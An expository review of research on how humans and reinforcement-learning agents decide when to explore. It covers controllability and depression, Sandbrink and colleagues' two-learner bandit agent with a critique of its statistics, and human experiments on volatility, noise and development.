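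Other findings on depression do not fit a general belief that nothing works. *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability* tested the prediction that people with more depressive traits would be less willing to make an effort in an uncontrollable environment. It found that people with higher depression scores were more sensitive to controllability when rewards were high. Someone who always believed they had no control would be less sensitive to it. A network trained to underestimate efficacy could still reproduce the finding, but only if its estimate changed with the environment instead of staying fixed at one low value.

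### Confidence and control in the brain

The brain study that the University of Oxford announced in August 2026 examined how people learn how much control they have. For the study, *Two prefrontal-subcortical circuits estimate controllability and reflect its impact on learning*, Liu, Spiering and colleagues (2026) combined functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which temporarily disrupts activity in part of the brain. They found that the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex tracks a person's confidence in each decision and uses it to estimate how much control the person has. It makes this estimate by interacting with the dorsal raphe nucleus, a brainstem region that supplies much of the brain's serotonin. Disrupting the prefrontal region impaired people's learning about control.

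This is stronger evidence than imaging alone could provide that the medial prefrontal cortex matters for judging control. The involvement of the dorsal raphe also fits earlier work, cited by Ligneul and colleagues, that links learned helplessness to the serotonin system and medial prefrontal cortex. However, confidence in a decision is different from an action prediction error. A player can be sure that an arm is good and still see the bet go to another arm, or doubt a choice that is then carried out as intended.

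Liu and colleagues also found that people's estimates of control were associated with changes in how the brain responded to outcomes, including in midbrain regions linked to dopamine and in prefrontal signals linked to assigning credit. This fits Sandbrink and Summerfield's suggestion that an agent needs to know its efficacy to attribute errors correctly. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues report no comparison with depressive, anxious or compulsive traits, so the reported results do not test the biased networks as models of those traits.

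### From traits to disorders

Participants in the treasure-hunt studies had no psychiatric diagnoses, although some reported more symptoms than others on questionnaires. Results from such groups may not apply to patients. For example, people with high compulsivity scores and people diagnosed with OCD tend to misjudge their confidence in opposite directions.

Even within OCD, people can misjudge their control in either direction, depending on the measure. People with OCD, or with many of its symptoms, show a weaker sense of agency on indirect measures but overestimate their control in situations where they have none. A single bias in one prediction unit probably could not reproduce both results unless the tasks also differed in some other way.

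The correlations also do not establish the direction of cause. Underestimating control could make a person less active and contribute to depression. Depression could also make people try less, leaving them with fewer chances to discover that their actions work. Poor sleep or a stressful period might affect both. In the networks, the false estimate came first because the researchers put it there, but this does not show that the same sequence occurs in people. A long-term study could test whether misjudged control precedes symptoms, and whether correcting it reduces them.

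People can also make the same choice because of different mistaken beliefs, so counting a player's observations can't show which belief they hold. Suppose a player with ten trials left never observes. They may believe that their efficacy is only 0.2, or that the better arm gives a reward just 60% of the time and the other 40%. In the second case, observing would not seem worthwhile even at full efficacy.

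The sleep task could help distinguish people who misjudge their efficacy from people who misjudge the arms' payoffs. A player who believes their efficacy is low has reason to sleep to improve it, while a player who thinks the arms are nearly equal has little reason to improve their control over which one they get. Testing the same people on both tasks, and asking them to estimate their efficacy and the arms' payoffs, would show which mistake each person was making.

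## Learning when to explore over a lifetime and in changing environments

To model how an animal learns over its life, Sandbrink and colleagues' 2024 conference paper borrowed the "single-life" setting from robotics, in which an agent has one long episode to earn as much reward as it can. Robots in the earlier work could draw on recorded experience of a similar task, such as demonstrations by an expert. Sandbrink's agent has no such record, but it starts with a tendency to try certain actions, which comes from training on many earlier lives, much as an animal's instincts come from evolution.

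### Two learners in one agent

The agent combines an extrinsic learner, which learns from rewards, with an intrinsic learner, which makes the agent more likely to choose certain arms regardless of the rewards it has received in its current life.

The extrinsic learner starts every life knowing nothing. It is a Q-learner, meaning that it keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of the reward from each arm $a$ and corrects it after each pull that gives a reward $r$:

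$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \eta\,[\,r - Q(a)\,].$$

All estimates start at zero. When payoffs are stable, the learning rate $\eta$ is one divided by the number of times that arm has been pulled, which makes $Q(a)$ the average of the arm's past rewards. When payoffs can change, $\eta$ stays at 0.1, so old rewards gradually count for less.

The intrinsic learner is an LSTM with 64 units. In the stable tasks, its only input is the agent's previous action. The REINFORCE algorithm trains the LSTM over 500,000 lives, adjusting the weights between lives to raise the total reward that the two learners earn together.

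On each pull, both learners assign a probability to every arm, and the agent draws its choice from a weighted average of the two:

$$\pi_{\text{agent}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{extr}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{intr}}.$$

Sandbrink and his co-authors set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Suppose there are ten arms and the Q-learner rates arm 7 the best, giving it a probability of 1. If the LSTM gives every arm a probability of 0.1, the agent pulls arm 7 with probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$ and pulls the other arms 45% of the time. If the LSTM later gives arm 7 a probability of 0.9, the agent pulls it with probability 0.95.

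The LSTM can learn to favour arm 7 without seeing any rewards. Once the Q-learner prefers an arm, the agent pulls it at least half the time, so past pulls show which arm has been giving high rewards. Repeating the most frequent action is therefore a good strategy late in life, and the LSTM learns it. It spreads its probabilities across the arms at first and later concentrates them on one, which the authors describe as a shift from exploration to habit.

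### Results with stable payoffs

Each life lasts 100 pulls. In the "random-payoff" task, the program draws the payoff of each of the ten arms from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at the start of each life. In the "fixed-arm" task, the first arm's payoff instead comes from a distribution with mean 10, so the good arm is in the same place in every life. In the "volatile" task, the program redraws payoffs during each life.

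The authors compared their agent with two rules of thumb, ε-greedy and UCB. They set ε to 0.5, so the ε-greedy player chose at random half the time. UCB picks the arm with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(a)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of pulls so far, $N(a)$ is the number on that arm and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. With $c = 1$, after 50 pulls, an arm tried twice gets a bonus of 1.40 and one tried 30 times gets 0.36. The authors gave exploration the same weight in UCB as in their own agent.

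| Task | Two learners | UCB | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random payoffs | 87.7 ± 25.9 | 72.9 ± 3.8 | 59.9 ± 3.7 |
| Fixed good arm | 999.9 ± 0.36 | 908.2 ± 3.2 | 532.7 ± 9.1 |
| 10% volatility | 47.0 ± 0.5 | 43.0 ± 5.0 | 20.0 ± 5.0 |
| 20% volatility | 32.0 ± 0.5 | 33.0 ± 4.0 | 18.0 ± 4.0 |
| 50% volatility | 12.0 ± 0.2 | 7.8 ± 4.0 | 17.0 ± 5.0 |

The scores are average total rewards with standard errors, calculated over five trained networks for the two-learner agent and over 100 test lives for the rules of thumb.

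The equal weighting puts ε-greedy at a large disadvantage. In the random-payoff task, the best of ten arms yields about 1.54 per pull on average, so an agent that knew the best arm from the start would earn about 154 over 100 pulls. A player with the same knowledge who chose at random half the time would earn only about 77, because random pulls earn nothing on average. The two-learner agent can exceed this limit because its LSTM can stop exploring. The high $\alpha$ was chosen to make the LSTM's influence easier to study, but a fair test of performance would tune each rule or let ε fall over time.

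In the fixed-arm task, neither ε-greedy nor UCB learned badly. A player who knew the good arm but chose at random half the time would earn about 550, close to ε-greedy's score of 532.7. UCB has to try each of the nine poor arms once, which lowers its reward by about 90 to 910, almost exactly what it scored. The two-learner agent did better because it had encountered the same good arm in training. Sandbrink and colleagues compare this to innate fear or attraction, and the task shows that their design can carry such knowledge from one lifetime to the next.

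The agent's near-perfect score is still surprising, because the Q-learner's estimates are all equal on the first pull. If it broke the tie at random, it would lose about 4.5 on average on that pull alone. The program may have broken ties by choosing the first arm on the list, which was the good one, or it may have picked the most probable arm instead of drawing at random.

A more serious problem affects the random-payoff task, where the printed statistics contradict each other. Sandbrink and colleagues report t values of 17.08 against ε-greedy and 17.06 against UCB. In their test, t is the difference between the scores divided by the standard error, so a standard error of 25.9 would give t values of only 1.07 and 0.57, far from significant. No single standard error can produce both reported values, because the lead of 27.8 over ε-greedy would require 1.63 and the lead of 14.8 over UCB would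 require 0.87. The later workshop version has the same figures. In the fixed-arm task, the standard errors and t values roughly agree.

The workshop version also contrasts UCB, whose bonus for an arm shrinks as the arm is chosen more often, with the LSTM, which increasingly prefers an arm it chooses often. But this comparison leaves out UCB's reward estimates. A UCB player also settles on a good arm once that arm's estimated reward outweighs the other arms' bonuses, as the score in the fixed-arm task suggests.

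### Results with changing payoffs

For the volatile task, the LSTM was trained on volatility levels from 0 to one third and from two thirds to 1. The tests at 10% and 20% therefore fell within its training range, while 50% fell in the gap. The LSTM encouraged more exploration as volatility rose, including at 50%, so the pattern it learned carried over to a level it had not been trained on.

A greater need for information may not fully explain this pattern. When volatility is 1, all strategies earn the same reward on average, so training on reward does not favor any arm, and the LSTM may spread its choices for that reason alone. At 50%, it could be partly exploring and partly choosing arbitrarily. Checking whether the agent returns to high-reward arms when it rediscovers them would help to distinguish the two.

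The agent scored slightly below UCB at 20% volatility and below ε-greedy at 50%. The paper's significance tests treat the scores of these two rules as exact, although they have standard errors of 4 or 5. The agent's leads over UCB, 4.0 points at 10% and 4.2 at 50%, could therefore be due to chance. Its leads over ε-greedy at 10% and 20% are much more secure.

All three methods may also have done worse than a simple rule. If each arm gives exactly the same reward until its payoff changes, a player who stays after a positive reward and switches arms after a negative one would earn about 64, 52 and 26 at the three volatility levels. The rule would do worse if rewards also varied randomly from pull to pull.

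The Q-learner's slow learning rate probably limits the agent's performance. If an arm's reward drops from a steady 2 to −1, the Q-learner needs eleven pulls to bring its estimate below zero. At 10% volatility, the reward will probably have changed again by then. The LSTM can respond sooner, but it controls only half of each choice.

### What makes motivation intrinsic

Sandbrink and colleagues define intrinsic motivation as motivation that does not depend on the agent's past rewards, although it may depend on its past actions. An animal that keeps repeating an action without ever receiving a reward for it would show intrinsic motivation. UCB's bonus is also intrinsic, because it depends only on how often the player has chosen each arm. Across lives, however, rewards do shape the LSTM's weights, as natural selection shapes an animal's inherited tendencies.

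The volatile task fits this definition less well because the LSTM receives the reward from each pull as input. It could learn which arms give high rewards, as an ordinary meta-RL network does, and so duplicate the Q-learner's work. Sandbrink and coauthors reply that the reward is there to alert the LSTM to changes, and that a signal of environmental change could replace it. But such a signal would carry much less information, since it could indicate that rewards had changed without revealing whether the current arm now gave 2 or −2. Replacing the LSTM's reward input with this signal would show how much of the agent's adaptation depends on the LSTM receiving the rewards themselves.

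The authors also expect that a meta-RL agent trained directly on the same tasks would outperform theirs. Such an agent only has to learn to choose well, while their LSTM has to guide a second learner that starts from nothing. They still prefer two learners because the Q-learner's estimates represent the actual rewards in the environment, and a researcher can see which choices come from those estimates and which from the LSTM.

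The usual way to encourage exploration is to add a reward for novelty. If an arm gives a reward of 3 and a designer adds 2 for novelty, a single learner will value the arm at 5 and must unlearn the extra 2 when the novelty wears off. With two learners, the estimate of the arm's reward stays at 3 because the push to explore is kept separate. This push also acts before the agent chooses, which matters for Sandbrink's aim of safe exploration.

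The division may also fit biology. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his colleagues have argued that animals receive no reward signal from the environment, so the reinforcement learner is a part of the animal's mind that gets its rewards from other parts. Sandbrink and colleagues think their design arguably supports this view, since only one part of their agent learns from rewards within a lifetime. They add that animals themselves must still learn from experience how to reach valuable outcomes.

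### How people respond to change and noise

The 2024 study did not test people. Evidence that human exploration depends on volatility comes from other experiments, and the early results are hard to interpret.

Ferguson, Fyshe and colleagues (2023), in *Humans Adopt Different Exploration Strategies Depending on the Environment*, gave 30 people a bandit task with four arms whose rewards changed gradually, then one with two arms whose rewards were stable. In the changing task, 20 participants were best fitted by a "win-stay, lose-shift" model, which repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one. In the stable task, 20 participants were best fitted by a softmax model, which chooses arms with higher estimated rewards more often and picks worse arms less often as the difference in estimated reward grows.

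The tasks differed in much besides volatility, including the number of arms and the type of reward. Participants also knew the two winning probabilities in the stable task, but not which arm had which. When the researchers required one model to fit both tasks, win-stay, lose-shift was no longer the best fit for any participant. A more robust result is that people who explored more in one task tended to explore more in the other, with a correlation of 0.44.

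In *Modelling human exploration with light-weight meta reinforcement learning algorithms*, Ferguson, Fyshe and White (2025) ran a larger experiment with 204 people, who each played two of three four-armed bandits. One bandit was stable, one changed gradually, and one changed suddenly every 20 to 30 pulls. The researchers measured how randomly people chose using the softmax model's "inverse temperature", which is lower when choices are more random. If two arms differ by 10 points, a player with an inverse temperature of 0.3 chooses the better arm 95% of the time, while a player with an inverse temperature of 0.1 chooses it 73% of the time.

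People chose more randomly under sudden change than in the stable bandit, and more randomly still under gradual change. The first result matches the direction of the effect in Sandbrink's simulations, where payoffs also change suddenly. The second suggests that a single measure of volatility cannot capture everything that matters about a changing environment. Ferguson and colleagues attribute all randomness in choice to exploration, but some of it may come from mistakes in learning.

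*Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (Lee, Rouault and Wyart, 2023) distinguished between these possibilities and tested noise and volatility separately. It compared a basic two-armed bandit with a noisier version and a volatile one, in samples of 154 and 142 people. Its model had separate terms for random choice and imprecise learning. In the volatile version, people chose more randomly but learned more precisely. Extra noise changed neither term significantly, although it made people switch arms more often. Both samples showed the same pattern.

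In theory, volatility and noise should have different effects on exploration. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, considers a player who can keep pulling one arm or give it up for a fixed payment at every step. The arm's worth is the payment that would make the player equally happy with either option. Piray proves that this worth equals the arm's estimated reward plus an exploration bonus, which never falls as volatility rises and never rises as noise increases.

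The proof for noise compares a player who sees rewards clearly with one who sees them through added noise. The first could always add noise to the observations and copy the second's strategy, so clearer information can never make the arm worth less. Volatility helps because it widens the range of values the arm might now have, and the player can keep the arm if it has improved and give it up if it has become worse.

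The size of the expected change in belief after one pull illustrates both effects. If the player's uncertainty about an arm's current value has variance $U$ and the noise has variance $s$, the pull shifts the estimate by an amount with variance

$$\frac{U^2}{U+s}.$$

With $U = 2$ and $s = 1$, the standard deviation of this shift is 1.15. Raising the noise $s$ to 4 reduces it to 0.82. If $s$ stays at 1 and more drift raises $U$ to 4, it increases to 1.79. A noisy arm still takes more pulls to learn about, but it is worth giving up less reward for each pull.

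UCB and similar rules do not capture this distinction when they respond only to total uncertainty. In Piray's simulations with four arms, when the arms differed mainly in noise, a UCB player lost 100 points relative to always choosing the best arm, while a player who never explored lost 85. When the arms differed mainly in volatility, UCB lost 139 and the player who never explored lost 323. A new rule that treats the two sources of uncertainty differently lost 74 when the arms differed mainly in noise and 103 when they differed mainly in volatility.

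Mistaking noise for change can also misdirect exploration. A simulated agent that could not recognise noise explored noisy arms 2.6 times as often as an agent that estimated both noise and change. The networks that misjudge their efficacy similarly explore the wrong amount because of a false belief about the environment.

In Piray's model, payoffs drift, so an arm's past payoff remains a useful guide to its current one. In Sandbrink's task, each change erases the old payoff. Piray leaves sudden changes as an open question, so his proof does not show that Sandbrink's LSTM was right to explore more at every level of volatility.

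People seem to plan less when the future is very unstable. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* describes a game in which players planned a route past treasure chests whose values could change before they arrived. Players planned less when the values were more volatile and when they had less control. Planning is different from trying out bandit arms, but the result is a reason to doubt that information-seeking always rises with volatility.

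The evidence on noise is also mixed. In two experiments with 1,001 and 747 people, *Nonlinear modulation of human exploration by distinct sources of uncertainty* found that people explored least when volatility and noise were balanced, and more when either dominated. Piray's theory does not predict the increase when noise dominates. Some of this increase could reflect confusion about which arm is best, because Lee and colleagues found that noise can make people switch more often without making their choice rule more random.

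*Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* provides some indirect support for the habit in Sandbrink's model. A standard reinforcement learning model failed to explain how strongly people stuck with their choices, and a model based on foraging fitted data from 270 people better at all three levels of volatility tested. An LSTM that favours the most frequent action would also make an agent stick with its choices, though nobody has fitted Sandbrink's model to these data.

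### Exploration across development

Sandbrink and colleagues link the shift from exploration to habit to human development, in which children explore widely and adults rely more on what they know. They also suggest that the model could simulate how early experience affects later exploration. A child who grows up in an unpredictable environment might learn to keep checking for changes, as the LSTM does when volatility is high.

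Age differences in exploration do appear in experiments. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, Lloyd, McKay and Furl (2025) asked 91 adolescents aged about 16 and 90 adults to collect apples from trees that yielded fewer with each harvest. Players could stay at a tree or spend six seconds travelling to a new one. Adolescents moved on sooner than adults in a stable orchard. Both groups chose more randomly in a volatile orchard, as did the best-performing simulated agent.

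Sandbrink's model does not yet explain this age difference. Its agent explores less over 100 pulls because it has learned about the ten arms. The adolescents and adults all started with an unfamiliar orchard, so the adults knew no more about its trees than the adolescents did. The LSTM's memory is also reset at the start of each life, and each life contains only one bandit, so the agent never meets a new task partway through life, as the adults did.

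A closer model of development would give the agent a series of bandits within one lifetime and let the LSTM keep its memory between them. If the agent explored less in each new bandit than in the one before, the decline would resemble growing up more than settling into a single task. Training would encourage this only if the bandits had something in common, so that what the agent learned early reduced its need to explore later.
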